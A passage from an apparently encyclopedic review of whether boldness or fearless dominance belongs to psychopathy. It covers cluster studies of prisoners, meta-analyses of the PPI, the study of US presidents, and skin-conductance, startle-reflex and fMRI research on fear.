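The triarchic model's account of where boldness comes from keeps much of Lykken's hypothesis. Patrick, Fowles and Krueger distinguish fearlessness, an underlying disposition, from boldness, one way of expressing it. They trace fearlessness to low threat sensitivity, meaning that the brain systems that prepare a person for danger react weakly.

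Fearlessness has a fairly obvious link to adventure, since heights and fast cars are less unpleasant for someone who feels little alarm. Its link to social assurance is less direct, but most people also find strangers, audiences and possible humiliation threatening. Someone who reacts weakly to these can speak up, take charge and shrug off an embarrassing failure. He will probably also get more practice than a shy person and so become better at it. This would explain why a scale meant to reflect fearlessness has so many items about persuasion and leadership. Still, people can be socially confident for other reasons, such as good looks, an outgoing nature or a privileged upbringing.

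The same disposition may also contribute to meanness. A child who doesn't fear punishment or retaliation has less reason to stop bullying. His parents may respond with harsher punishments, which don't work either, and the relationship may deteriorate until he has little affection for them or wish to please them. He might also find it hard to sympathize with a frightened victim if he has rarely been frightened himself. Patrick, Fowles and Krueger thus offer a speculative explanation, missing from Lykken's theory, of how low fear could make someone cold as well as reckless.

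In this theory, whether a fearless child becomes only bold or also mean would depend on upbringing and on other inherited traits, such as how readily the child forms attachments. Disinhibition arises largely separately, from a general weakness of self-control. This departs from Lykken's hypothesis and fits the finding that boldness and disinhibition are almost unrelated.

The relation between boldness and meanness fits the theory less well. If both grow partly out of low fear, people who have one should tend to have the other, but the two are only slightly correlated. Perhaps a good upbringing turns fearless children toward boldness and a bad one toward meanness, which would lower the correlation. As with Lykken's heroes, however, that explanation makes the theory harder to test.

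### Calm and aggressive prisoners

If boldness belongs to at least one form of psychopathy, some of the people whom the PCL-R identifies as psychopaths should be bold, even though it does not measure nervousness. Researchers have looked for such people with cluster analysis, a method of sorting people into groups with similar scores without deciding in advance what the groups should look like.

The studies that matter most here used a version called model-based clustering, which treats the scores as a mixture of bell-shaped groups. The computer fits one group, then two, three and so on, and keeps the number that fits best after a penalty for each extra group. It then assigns each person to their most probable group. The method can divide a continuous range into groups, as one might divide men into tall and short, so a cluster is not necessarily a distinct kind of person.

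In *Identifying Psychopathy Subtypes on the Basis of Personality Structure*, Hicks, Markon and colleagues (2004) grouped 96 male prisoners who had scored 30 or more on the PCL-R by their answers to a general personality questionnaire. Two groups emerged. The emotionally stable men rarely felt stressed and were ambitious and dominant. The aggressive men had more anger and distress, poorer self-restraint and little closeness to other people. They also reported more fights and an earlier first arrest. The two groups look much like Karpman's primary and secondary psychopaths.

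The emotionally stable group scored well above the aggressive group on estimated fearless dominance (d = .88). If the scores follow a bell curve, about 81 percent of the stable men scored higher than the average aggressive man. The stable group also scored higher than prisoners who were not psychopathic (d = .73).

However, the estimates of fearless dominance came from the same questionnaire that Hicks and colleagues had used to sort the men. Calm and confidence helped define the stable group, so it was almost bound to score high on a measure of those traits. The comparison with other prisoners has a similar problem, because the calmer part of nearly any group will be calmer than average.

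If scores varied about as much in every group, the two figures also imply that the aggressive psychopaths were slightly less bold than the nonpsychopathic prisoners, by roughly 0.15 standard deviations. If the stable and aggressive groups were the same size, psychopathic prisoners as a whole would have been only about 0.3 standard deviations bolder than the others. The study therefore shows that some men with very high PCL-R scores are calm and confident, but not that most are.

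*Identifying subtypes among offenders with antisocial personality disorder* (Poythress, Edens and colleagues, 2010) used a much larger sample of 691 men from prisons and court-ordered drug treatment. *Using the Psychopathic Personality Inventory to identify subtypes of antisocial personality disorder* (Cox, Edens and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure. The 2010 study clustered the men using three of the four PCL-R facets and questionnaires about anxiety, avoidance of danger, sensitivity to reward and childhood abuse. It left out the antisocial facet because all the men already had a diagnosis based on antisocial conduct.

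Four main groups emerged:

| Group | Men | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Primary psychopaths | 141 | Charm, grandiosity and callousness; strong interest in rewards |
| Secondary psychopaths | 153 | High anxiety, more childhood abuse, moderate psychopathic traits |
| Fearful psychopaths | 190 | Psychopathic dealings with others, but strong avoidance of danger |
| Nonpsychopathic offenders | 195 | No marked elevation in callousness, charm, anxiety or abuse |

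The primary psychopaths scored higher on fearless dominance than the secondary psychopaths (d = .58) and the nonpsychopathic offenders (d = .73). This time the scores came from the PPI, which was not used in the clustering. But the clustering did use anxiety and avoidance of danger, which are nearly the reverse of stress immunity and fearlessness, two of the three subscales in fearless dominance. So low anxiety was again partly built into the primary group.

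In 2011, Poythress and Hall checked how much this mattered by looking only at the third subscale, social potency, which measures social confidence. The primary psychopaths still scored higher than the secondary psychopaths (d = .55) and the nonpsychopathic offenders (d = .64). Low anxiety in the clustering cannot easily explain differences that large.

The check is useful but limited. The clustering variables also included the PCL-R's interpersonal facet, which covers charm and grandiosity, traits related to social confidence. More importantly for Lykken's hypothesis, the subscale that survives the objection is the one least related to fear. It is better evidence that primary psychopaths are socially assured than that they are fearless.

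The fearful psychopaths are a further difficulty. Nobody had predicted this group, and it was larger than the primary one. Its members had the interpersonal traits of psychopathy but seemed timid by temperament, so low fear can hardly be necessary for those traits. Advocates of the triarchic model can accept this more easily than Lykken could, because they allow for psychopathy without boldness. The groups may also be somewhat unstable. Cox and colleagues tried to sort the same men into the same four groups using the PPI alone, and overall accuracy was poor.

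Other studies have found calm and anxious groups. Cox and colleagues summarize a study by Skeem and colleagues of 123 violent offenders in Sweden, all with PCL-R totals of 29 or more. The anxious men were more irritable and withdrawn and less assertive than the calm ones, but no more impulsive. This supports Lilienfeld and Patrick because it suggests that equally impulsive psychopaths can differ a good deal in poise.

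But the split may not be specific to psychopathy. In *Identifying Personality Subtypes Based on the Five-Factor Model Dimensions in Male Prisoners*, Claes, Tavernier and colleagues found an emotionally stable group and an aggressive group among 110 Flemish prisoners not selected for psychopathy. If prisoners in general divide this way, the calm psychopaths in the other studies may simply be calm people who are also psychopathic. This interpretation is nearly the same as the triarchic model's, but a critic could reasonably ask why calmness should then count as part of the disorder.

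### Looking outside prisons

Another reason Lilienfeld and Patrick give for not relying too heavily on prison research is that a poised, persuasive psychopath may avoid arrest or find a lawful career that suits him. Psychopaths in prison would then be less bold on average than psychopaths in general. Lilienfeld and Watts argue that the PCL-R underrepresents boldness because Hare developed and first tested it with prisoners.

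Correlations between questionnaires partly fit this explanation. Fearless dominance usually correlates between .20 and .45 with Factor 1 of the PCL-R, mostly toward the lower end. Across five studies with 1,274 participants, however, it correlated .53 with the corresponding part of Hare's self-report scale. The relationship was weak or absent on Levenson and colleagues' well-known self-report scale.

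These figures depend heavily on each test's questions, since a questionnaire with items about confidence and daring will correlate with boldness whether or not those items belong in a measure of psychopathy. The results for the Elemental Psychopathy Assessment are more informative, because Lynam, Miller and their colleagues developed it. Fearless dominance correlated between .46 and .57 with its total score in three studies, so their own measure includes a good deal of the boldness that Miller and Lynam want to leave out of psychopathy.

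### The presidents

Politics is one place to look for successful bold people. In *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency*, Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012) studied the 42 US presidents up to George W. Bush. They expected bolder presidents to have performed better.

Since most of the presidents were dead, the study relied on ratings that Rubenzer and Faschingbauer had collected from 121 biographers, journalists and other experts. Each expert completed a standard 240-item personality questionnaire about a president as he was in the five years before he took office. The study then used a published formula to estimate fearless dominance from the answers. Popular Science's *Fearless Dominance* (2012) reports that Theodore Roosevelt scored highest, followed by John F. Kennedy and Franklin Roosevelt. Rutherford B. Hayes and Zachary Taylor, whom few people count among the great presidents,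 came fifth and sixth.

The researchers compared these estimates with polls of historians on presidential performance. In a 2009 C-SPAN poll, bolder presidents were rated higher overall and on persuading the public, setting an agenda, handling crises and dealing with Congress, but not significantly higher on moral authority, international relations or administrative skill. Self-centered impulsivity, which the researchers estimated in the same way, was unrelated to any of these ratings. It was associated with resolutions in Congress to impeach the president and with tolerating unethical behavior by subordinates.

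The effects of boldness were small. Fearless dominance accounted for 6.4 percent of the variation in public persuasiveness and 3.6 percent in overall performance (correlations of about .25 and .19). On average, only about four experts rated each president, and they agreed only moderately about how bold he had been.

Hindsight is a more serious worry. The experts knew how each presidency had turned out, and someone who admires Franklin Roosevelt's handling of the Depression may well remember him as a fearless younger man. Lilienfeld and colleagues removed eight historians who had rated both personality and performance in the C-SPAN poll, and the results hardly changed. That rules out bias from using the same raters for both, but not the effect of a reputation that all historians know. Some of the study's supposedly objective results have the same weakness, because the experts who rated a president's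 personality also rated how many new programs he had started and whether others viewed him as a world figure.

Even if the bolder presidents did govern better, the link to psychopathy is weak. Estimated fearless dominance correlated only .16 and .18 with estimates of the two PCL-R factors, so the bold presidents were hardly more psychopathic in other respects than the timid ones. The study modestly supports Lykken's idea that fearlessness can help people succeed, but bold presidents would also have done better if boldness were a healthy trait unrelated to psychopathy.

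## The case against boldness as part of psychopathy

The American psychologists Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam think boldness is a healthy trait that has little to do with psychopathy. In their view, psychopaths are callous, exploitative people with poor self-control. Some are also calm and outgoing, but so are many healthy people. Miller and Lynam suggest that someone who scores high only on fearless dominance may be "among the more psychologically healthy individuals" in the population. Robert Hare, who developed the PCL-R, and his colleague Craig Neumann are also skeptical that boldness is part of psychopathy.

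### Construct validity

Researchers have no direct measure of psychopathy to check a questionnaire against. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described the usual alternative in 1955. Researchers predict what else should be true of psychopathic people, then test whether it is true of people with high scores. Cronbach and Meehl called the set of predicted relationships a nomological network. A questionnaire has construct validity if its scores relate to other things as the network predicts.

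If high scores on a new psychopathy scale correlate with lying, callousness and high scores on older psychopathy scales, that is evidence that the new scale measures psychopathy. If they correlate mainly with cheerfulness, either the scale measures something else or psychopaths are more cheerful than researchers thought. Miller and Lynam draw the first kind of conclusion about fearless dominance, while Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues draw the second.

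### Miller and Lynam's meta-analysis

Miller and Lynam did a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. They searched a psychology database for every published article that used the PPI and checked reference lists for any they had missed. They kept the studies that reported results for each of the two PPI factors, which left 61 samples from 49 publications. The samples included students, prisoners, psychiatric patients and members of the public.

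When a study reported several correlations of the same kind, such as two for different forms of aggression, they averaged these correlations so that the study counted only once. They then converted each correlation r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], because the margin of error of z, unlike that of r, hardly depends on how large the correlation is. Larger samples had more weight in the final average. For example, a correlation of .10 among 100 people and one of .20 among 400 would average about .18, rather than the unweighted .15. They reported averages only for outcomes with at least six results.

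| Outcome | Fearless dominance | Self-centered impulsivity |
|---|---|---|
| Other psychopathy measures: total | .16 | .51 |
| Other psychopathy measures: Factor 1 | .23 | .38 |
| Other psychopathy measures: Factor 2 | .07 | .56 |
| Antisocial behavior | .12 | .36 |
| Aggression | −.04 | .42 |
| Substance use | .07 | .26 |
| Antisocial personality disorder | .07 | .53 |
| Anxiety | −.35 | .25 |
| Neuroticism | −.50 | .30 |
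| Extraversion | .50 | −.11 |
| Agreeableness | −.10 | −.49 |
| Conscientiousness | .00 | −.51 |
| Impulsivity | −.01 | .54 |
| Sensation seeking | .47 | .44 |
| Empathy | −.09 | −.23 |

People who score high on self-centered impulsivity tend to be aggressive, antisocial and disagreeable, as one would expect of psychopaths, while those who score high on fearless dominance are mostly unworried and sociable. Squaring the correlations in the first row shows that fearless dominance accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in other psychopathy scores, and self-centered impulsivity for about 26 percent.

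Some of these differences are less impressive than they look. Impulsiveness is a large part of self-centered impulsivity, so a correlation of .54 with other measures of impulsivity was almost guaranteed. Self-centered impulsivity also correlates positively with anxiety and, at .48, with borderline personality disorder, a condition of unstable moods and relationships. Neither fits Cleckley's calm patients, so this factor does not match some of the older predictions about psychopathy.

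In studies that used the PCL-R or its variants, fearless dominance shared less than 4 percent of its variance with Factor 1, which covers grandiosity, lying and callousness. Before the meta-analysis, some researchers thought the two measured much the same thing. Fearless dominance correlates more with Factor 1 of other measures than with Factor 2, but self-centered impulsivity correlates with Factor 1 more strongly than fearless dominance does.

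Those researchers had also argued that fearless dominance and Factor 1 have similar correlations with other variables, including a weak one with antisocial behavior. Miller and Lynam reply that the similarity often came from partial correlations, which estimate how Factor 1 relates to an outcome among people with the same Factor 2 score. In one study, Factor 1 correlated .35 with antisocial behavior, but −.01 after adjusting for Factor 2. Since the two factors are usually correlated, the unadjusted figure better describes people who score high on Factor 1.

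The PPI total rarely predicted psychopathic behavior better than self-centered impulsivity alone, although it should have if fearless dominance added something useful. Both correlated .51 with other psychopathy measures, but the total correlated only .31 with externalizing behavior (here an average of antisocial behavior, aggression and substance use), compared with .45 for self-centered impulsivity. Including boldness therefore seems to make the score a weaker predictor. Miller and Lynam note, however, that this comparison cannot show whether boldness makes impulsive people worse.

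The correlations behind these averages also varied considerably. Fearless dominance correlated more strongly with antisocial behavior in studies that used the revised PPI than in studies that estimated it from a general personality questionnaire. Publication bias is less of a concern, because journals tend to prefer large correlations, which would have made fearless dominance look more relevant to psychopathy than it is.

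### Boldness and empathy

The empathy result helps show whether fearless people are also cold. Across six samples with 1,535 people in total, the average correlation between fearless dominance and empathy was −.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −.14 to −.04. Bold people were slightly less empathic than others, but boldness accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in empathy. If the scores follow bell curves, the bolder of two randomly chosen people would be the less empathic one about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Results were similar across the samples, which was unusual in this meta-analysis.

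This is evidence against the idea that low fear makes people cold, but only to the extent that fearless dominance measures low fear, and much of that scale measures social confidence. The correlation for self-centered impulsivity, −.23, is also weaker than one might expect if the scale captures meanness, as Miller and Lynam think it does. One reason may be that Coldheartedness, the PPI subscale closest to a lack of empathy, isn't part of either factor.

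### Two later meta-analyses

Marcus, Fulton and Edens (2013), in *The two-factor model of psychopathic personality*, did their own meta-analysis of research with the PPI. They found that its two factors were at most weakly correlated and had different, sometimes opposite, relationships with other traits. Fearless dominance did not correlate highly with most other psychopathy measures, and they too thought this raised questions about its place in psychopathy. Edens had co-written the 2012 defense of fearless dominance, so hostility to boldness is unlikely to explain their doubts. But the two teams must have drawn on many of the same studies, so their agreement is stronger evidence for the soundness of the calculations than for the soundness of the original studies.

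In *An examination of the Triarchic Model of psychopathy's nomological network*, Sleep, Weiss and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on the triarchic scales. They found that boldness went mainly with good adjustment and had only small correlations with externalizing behavior. This extended the result to a questionnaire other than the PPI, which makes it less likely that the PPI's particular questions explain it. Miller and Lynam co-wrote the review, so it was not an independent check.

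Sleep and colleagues also found that the triarchic model's other two traits, meanness and disinhibition, both predicted what a measure of psychopathy should predict. But they predicted much the same things, so it is unclear how well the scales separate the two traits.

The weak correlations between the parts of the PPI may also mean that psychopathy is not a syndrome, a set of signs that tend to occur together. If it is a combination of separate traits, those traits need not be correlated in the general population for some people to have them all. In a 2013 comment on Marcus and colleagues' results, Lilienfeld argued that dismissing fearless dominance as irrelevant was inconsistent with the many other findings about it.

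*Heterogeneity in Content and Psychopathies* (2013), another comment on the same meta-analysis, noted that the PPI's factors were essentially uncorrelated. This is also a problem for the critics, because if a trait must correlate with the rest of the PPI to count as psychopathic, then coldheartedness, which Miller and Lynam consider central, is in doubt too. They can still defend keeping it because it correlates with other psychopathy questionnaires and with antagonism toward people. Their case against boldness therefore has to rest on evidence from outside the PPI.

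### Psychopathy as low agreeableness and low conscientiousness

Miller and Lynam prefer to describe psychopathy with the five-factor model, a standard account of personality whose traits are neuroticism, extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. On their account, psychopaths are above all very low in agreeableness, which makes them deceitful, exploitative and callous. They are also low in conscientiousness, which makes them impulsive and irresponsible. Both traits vary among ordinary people, so the account does not require a special defect such as weak fear.

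This account explains why psychopathy scales with different names give similar results. *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression*, a 2025 meta-analysis, cites work by Lynam and Miller on what such scales have in common. For instance, scales called "callous affect" and "erratic lifestyle" both reflect low agreeableness and low conscientiousness, though the second also reflects anger. Hyatt, Crowe and colleagues (2019), in *Components of the Triarchic Model of Psychopathy*, found that the triarchic traits and the five factors largely correlate with the same variables. If so, the triarchic model may be describing familiar traits under new names.

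In the five-factor model, boldness corresponds to low neuroticism combined with high extraversion. Miller and Lynam call this combination "stable extraversion", an idea they take from Hans Eysenck and Stanley Rachman. They point out that happy people and people with high self-esteem have similar traits.

The critics also dispute the argument that boldness explains successful psychopaths. Miller and Lynam cite a 2010 study in which psychologists and lawyers rated the personalities of successful psychopaths they had known. The successful psychopaths differed from criminal ones mainly in being more conscientious. They were also highly antagonistic, unlike typical high scorers on fearless dominance. A ruthless executive may therefore owe his success more to good planning than to a lack of fear. However, the raters described people they already considered successful psychopaths, so the results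 depend on what they thought the term meant.

Narcissism is harder for the critics to explain. Fearless dominance correlated more strongly with this traditional feature of psychopathy (.37) than self-centered impulsivity did (.23). Miller and Lynam found that the correlation with fearless dominance came entirely from the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that some researchers think measures healthy self-regard. The correlation was .52 with this questionnaire but averaged almost exactly zero in two samples that used the psychiatric criteria for narcissistic personality disorder. Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues reply that the questionnaire also covers entitlement, vanity and exhibitionism, and that fearless dominance correlates with all seven of its subscales. Their reply is reasonable evidence that fearless dominance is related to arrogance, but two samples are too few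 to show much about its relation to the disorder.

A more serious objection comes from the five-factor research. Experts have used the five-factor model to describe a typical psychopath, and two studies found that fearless dominance correlated .47 and .50 with how closely people matched that description. If the description contained only low agreeableness and low conscientiousness in equal parts, the correlation would be about .07 at most, given the correlations in the table. The experts' description must therefore include other traits, presumably including some of the calm and assertiveness that the critics want to leave out.

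### Does fearless dominance fit Lykken's theory?

Miller and Lynam doubt that fearless dominance is a good measure of psychopathy in general, and they also doubt that it measures the fearless temperament Lykken had in mind. Lykken thought that primary psychopaths lacked fear in particular, but people high in fearless dominance also report less anger and sadness. He also distinguished fear from neuroticism, and fearless dominance looks more like low neuroticism than low fear.

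To support this last point, they use Tellegen's trait of constraint, which grew partly out of Lykken's own questionnaire. Fearless dominance correlated only −.17 with constraint, while self-centered impulsivity correlated −.54. The comparison is not entirely fair, because constraint covers much more than avoidance of danger. Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues cite more direct evidence from students, among whom fearless dominance correlated −.41 with a questionnaire about specific fears. They conclude that fearless dominance cannot be only stable extraversion.

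Fowles's version of the theory seems better supported, since fearless dominance had its largest correlation, −.57, with a questionnaire about the behavioral inhibition system. But in an earlier meta-analysis, Poythress and colleagues had concluded that this questionnaire mostly measures a general tendency toward negative emotions, and they asked researchers to stop using it to test Lykken's hypothesis.

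The results for antisocial behavior are a greater problem for Lykken. He thought ordinary parenting tends to fail with fearless children. If so, fearless people should be more antisocial on average, even if some become heroes. He also expected weak fear to produce all of Cleckley's criteria, so fearless people should be more selfish and impulsive too. Yet fearless dominance correlated only .06 with externalizing behavior and .05 with self-centered impulsivity.

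Fearlessness by itself may do little to make people psychopathic, or fearless dominance may be a bad measure of fearlessness. If it is a bad measure, defenders of fearless dominance cannot easily appeal to Lykken for support. *Evaluating the Structure of Psychopathic Personality Traits*, a meta-analysis of PPI data from more than 18,000 people, provides some evidence for the second possibility. In community samples the subscales formed the usual two factors, but among offenders the fearlessness subscale did not group with social influence and stress immunity. Enjoying danger and being at ease with people may be largely separate traits in offenders, the group in which Lykken tested his theory.

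### Must every part of a disorder be harmful?

Critics also object to boldness on principle. Hare and Neumann wrote in 2008 that psychiatrists usually define disorders by poor adjustment rather than good adjustment. Fuller, Gatner and Douglas (2022) similarly argue in *Concurrent, Convergent, and Discriminant Validity of the DSM-5 Section III Psychopathy Specifier* that psychopathy must involve some distress or impairment to be a disorder. If boldness goes with good functioning, they argue, boldness scales may just be measuring self-assurance.

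Miller and Lynam find support for this in *The Mask of Sanity*. Cleckley discussed 11 conditions that a doctor might confuse with psychopathy, including psychosis, alcoholism and ordinary criminality. Good mental health was not on the list. But Cleckley also wrote that everything about the typical psychopath was likely to suggest "a robust mental health", so he evidently thought people could mistake psychopathy for good mental health.

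Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues reply that the argument from maladjustment is nearly circular. If researchers assume that every part of psychopathy must be harmful, no finding could show that a useful trait belongs to it. A disorder must do some harm as a whole, but not every feature of it has to.

Defenders of boldness add that the PCL-R also has some healthy associations. Babiak, Neumann and Hare (himself a critic of boldness) studied corporate professionals in training for leadership. Those with higher PCL-R scores were rated worse on management style and as team players, but better on communication, creativity and strategic thinking. If healthy associations count against boldness, as the critics argue, these results should count against the PCL-R too.

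The critics' best answer is to drop the principle that a disorder can have no benefits and ask what boldness contributes to a diagnosis. Miller and Lynam argue that someone high in meanness or disinhibition can be psychopathic whether or not he is bold, whereas a bold person with neither trait is not. Their argument makes boldness less central to psychopathy, and it fits the fearful but manipulative offenders whom Poythress and colleagues found.

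This answer is convincing for meanness but less so for disinhibition. Someone who loses his temper, forgets appointments and spends his rent money may be kind and honest. Few people would call him a psychopath, and he would not count as one under the triarchic model either. Disinhibition, like boldness, is then not enough on its own to make someone a psychopath, and only meanness has a special claim to be the core of psychopathy.

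The critics can also question the analogy with hypomania, because confident attitudes correlated more strongly with hypomanic symptoms (.26) than fearless dominance does with other measures of psychopathy (.16). The difference is modest, but a pleasant feature is easier to accept as part of a disorder if it usually occurs with the disorder's other features.

Miller and Lynam would allow boldness to be a diagnostic specifier, a label that describes a variety of a disorder without defining the disorder. The *DSM-5*, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, has a similar psychopathy specifier in its section on emerging models. Clinicians can add it to a diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder if the person has low anxiety, little social withdrawal and a strong wish for attention.

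Fuller and colleagues tested the specifier with 224 students and 306 adults who reported recent crimes, and found limited support for two of its three parts. In earlier research they cite, people who wanted more attention scored higher on Factor 1 of psychopathy, but people with low anxiety tended to be less psychopathic. Adding the three parts together could therefore obscure the one part that does indicate psychopathy.

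### How much depends on the PCL-R

Miller and Lynam took most of their predictions from research with the PCL-R. They said they did so because most PPI studies had used the same standard, and because the PCL-R was the best-tested measure and broadly consistent with Cleckley's account. It also predicts crime and violence, which they consider the main reason people are interested in psychopathy. They acknowledged that other researchers might prefer predictions from Lykken or Fowles.

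The choice of psychopathy measure affects how strongly boldness correlates with it. Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues point out that the PCL-R touches on boldness mainly through its items on superficial charm and grandiosity. Its weak correlation with fearless dominance therefore partly reflects which traits Hare included. Fearless dominance correlated .40 even with the impulsive and antisocial conduct section of Hare's self-report scale. A later meta-analysis of measures not derived from the PCL-R also found stronger links with boldness.

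Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues also accuse the critics of reducing psychopathy to antisocial personality disorder. This accusation has some support, because self-centered impulsivity, which the critics consider a good measure of psychopathy, correlated about as strongly with antisocial personality disorder (.53) as with other psychopathy measures (.51). The critics can answer that callousness separates the two conditions, but then they need a measure that captures callousness better than self-centered impulsivity does.

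Changing the standard would not remove all the evidence against boldness, because the correlations with aggression, substance use and empathy do not depend on PCL-R scores. *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression* also found that the more boldness a psychopathy measure contains, the more weakly it predicts sexual aggression. But the choice of such outcomes reflects the view that psychopathy is mainly about harm to others. Someone who thinks it is partly about poise would not expect that part to predict assault. Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues concede that both interpretations of the evidence may be legitimate, although they think their own fits the clinical descriptions better.

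Neumann and his collaborators have continued to defend the PCL-R's four facets, which they see as related parts of one broader syndrome, whereas they see the triarchic traits as separate building blocks. In *Validating a Four-Factor Model of Psychopathic Personality from the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure*, Roy, Mezhenska and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the four facets from the triarchic questionnaire. Neumann chose 23 of its 58 statements because they seemed to match the facets. The resulting model fitted the answers of 1,064 members of the public and 159 British prisoners reasonably well. The researchers argue that some of the questionnaire's other content lies outside psychopathy.

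The good fit shows that a PCL-R-style measure can be built from the triarchic questionnaire. We can infer little from it about the 35 statements Neumann left out, because he chose the other 23 with the four facets in mind. He also avoided statements that lower a person's score when they agree, so he may have left some out because of their wording. The interpersonal group he built also includes dominance, which is part of boldness too.

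## Do psychopathic people react less to threat?

Lykken's hypothesis is about how people react to danger, but questionnaires record only what people say about themselves. Psychologists have therefore threatened volunteers with shocks, loud noises and alarming pictures while recording their sweat, heartbeats, blinks and brain activity. Sweat and blink measurements usually show a weaker reaction in at least some psychopathic people, but the brain scan results are much less consistent.

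### Waiting for a shock

In 1965 Robert Hare suggested that psychopaths have an unusually steep gradient of fear, meaning that their fear stays low while a punishment is some way off and rises only when it is close. Such a burglar might panic when the police knock at his door, but he would have feared them too little while planning the burglary to be deterred.

Hare tested this with a procedure called the countdown. A prisoner watches numbers appear one after another, knowing that at a particular number he will get an electric shock he can't prevent. Electrodes on his hand record his skin conductance, which shows how early he begins to sweat and how quickly the sweating increases.

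During the countdown to the shock, psychopathic prisoners' skin conductance rose less than other prisoners'. Eisenbarth, Patrick and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy*, describe the countdown as a cornerstone of later theories about psychopathy. Other researchers have found similar results with blasts of noise instead of shocks. One objection to Lykken's maze is that psychopaths may have been too intent on finding the correct levers to take in the punishments. The countdown avoids this objection because participants have no levers to find or money to win.

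In fear conditioning, unlike the countdown, people have to learn for themselves which signal means danger. They usually see or hear two signals several times each, one that ends in a shock and one that never does. The researcher then subtracts the reaction to the safe signal from the reaction to the dangerous one, because some people sweat at almost anything and only the difference shows that a person has learned to fear one signal. Lykken's conditioning results in 1957 were debatable, but Hare and others later found more clearly that psychopathic prisoners sweated less than other prisoners at a signal for shock.

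The shocks may hurt psychopaths less, which would give them less to dread. In 1972 Hare found that psychopathic prisoners sweated less than others during an actual injection. According to Eisenbarth and colleagues, people outside prison with high psychopathy scores also tolerate more pain than others and show weaker brain responses to it. To address this problem, later experimenters have often adjusted the shock for each person until everyone finds it about equally unpleasant.

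### Dry palms and a racing heart

In the earlier experiments that Arnett and colleagues summarized, several of them by Hare, psychopaths' hearts sped up after a warning as much as other people's or more. This suggests that psychopaths' bodies aren't just sluggish, because if they were, their hearts should also react weakly.

Fowles thought that heart rate reflected readiness to act and sweating reflected anxiety. Hare explained the mismatch differently, using the physiological theory that Lykken had applied to the adrenaline experiment. According to that theory, a racing heart goes with shutting out unpleasant events. On this view, a psychopath who sees the countdown notices the threat and braces himself against it, and his palms stay dry because the bracing works. He would then cope well with fear rather than feel little of it.

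Sweating and heart rate may also be linked to different psychopathic traits. Bertoldi, Patrick and colleagues (2025), in *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task*, describe a study in which Wang and colleagues gave boys a countdown to a loud noise. Manipulative, deceitful boys sweated less often during the task, while callous and impulsive boys had a larger rise in heart rate as they waited. A prisoner with all of these traits could show both reactions, and a single mechanism would not have to explain them. However, this is only one study of children, and at least one study of adults points the other way. Kyranides and colleagues found that bold young adults had weaker heart-rate reactions to unpleasant pictures.

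The heart-rate results also depend on who takes part. In 2001 Ishikawa and colleagues recruited men through employment agencies in Los Angeles and measured their heart rates under stress. Men with high PCL-R scores and a criminal conviction reacted less than usual, while men with similarly high scores and no convictions reacted more than usual. This doesn't fit well with the suggestion that prison research misses the boldest psychopaths because they avoid arrest. The men without convictions seem to have been more easily aroused, which may have made them more careful.

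Neither heart rate nor skin conductance is specific to fear. Heart rate also rises with effort and excitement, and a gambler's palms may sweat as the roulette wheel slows. Bertoldi and colleagues acknowledge that skin conductance reflects arousal in general. A better test of Lykken's hypothesis would use a reaction that increases when people feel threatened but not when they are pleasantly excited.

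### The startle reflex

A sudden loud noise makes people blink, and they blink harder if they already feel threatened. Psychologists call this increase fear-potentiated startle. Exciting but pleasant scenes can make people sweat, but they tend to weaken the blink, so the reflex helps distinguish fear from excitement. The blink is also hard to fake because it begins within a fraction of a second.

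Christopher Patrick, Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang used this reflex in 1993 to study male offenders whom they had assessed with the PCL-R. The general procedure has four steps:

1. The experimenter tapes small electrodes below one eye to record the muscle that closes it.
2. The person looks at a series of pictures, some pleasant, some neutral and some unpleasant, such as an aimed gun or an attacker.
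3. During some of the pictures, a short burst of noise comes without warning.
4. The experimenter compares the size of the blinks during each kind of picture.

Most people blink harder when the noise interrupts an unpleasant picture, but the psychopathic offenders did not. This difference was clearest in men with the highest scores on Factor 1 of the PCL-R, which covers personality and emotion. Factor 2 scores did not account for the effect.

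The pictures posed no real danger, so the psychopaths might just have been less absorbed in them. Patrick therefore used a real threat in a 1994 study. A visual display warned offenders that a blast of noise was coming, and while they waited, he measured how strongly they blinked at other sounds. Those with high Factor 1 scores again showed less startle potentiation, whatever their Factor 2 scores. They also sweated less at the warning, especially after Patrick adjusted for Factor 2. Other teams have since found weak startle potentiation in offenders, including a group of Spanish prisoners, and in people outside prison.

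The startle results are some of the best evidence for Lykken's hypothesis, because the startle reflex differs between threat and other kinds of excitement. They also agree with the findings on sweating. The difference between the two factors fits his hypothesis too. He never claimed that all criminals were fearless, so an impulsive thief with ordinary feelings should have a normal startle blink.

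But a high scorer on Factor 1 may be charming and self-assured, cold and remorseless, or both. Patrick and his collaborators argue that boldness causes the weak startle, since it is the trait that most distinguishes Factor 1 from Factor 2. That argument is not very strong, because fearless dominance and Factor 1 overlapped so little in Miller and Lynam's meta-analysis. The men who did not blink harder could have been unusual mainly for their callousness.

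### Brain scans of fear conditioning

Researchers have also looked for signs of weak fear in the brain, especially in the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain that helps people and other animals learn what is dangerous. They mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen. Active brain tissue receives extra oxygen-rich blood, so fMRI gives an indirect and rather slow measure of activity in each region.

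Niels Birbaumer and colleagues published the best-known study of this kind in 2005, with 20 participants. According to López and colleagues, the psychopathic participants had less activity than the others in the left amygdala and several connected regions, including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, while learning which signal led to pain. They seemed to understand which signal was dangerous, but did not react to it emotionally.

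More than a decade later, Schultz, Balderston and colleagues (2016) reported nearly the opposite in *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*. They criticized earlier research for using low PCL-R cutoffs, poorly matched comparison groups, or unusual punishments such as a bad smell. Their participants all came from one medium-security prison in Wisconsin. After exclusions for head movement, equipment failure and other problems, they had 19 psychopaths with PCL-R scores of at least 30, and 31 other prisoners with scores of 20 or less.

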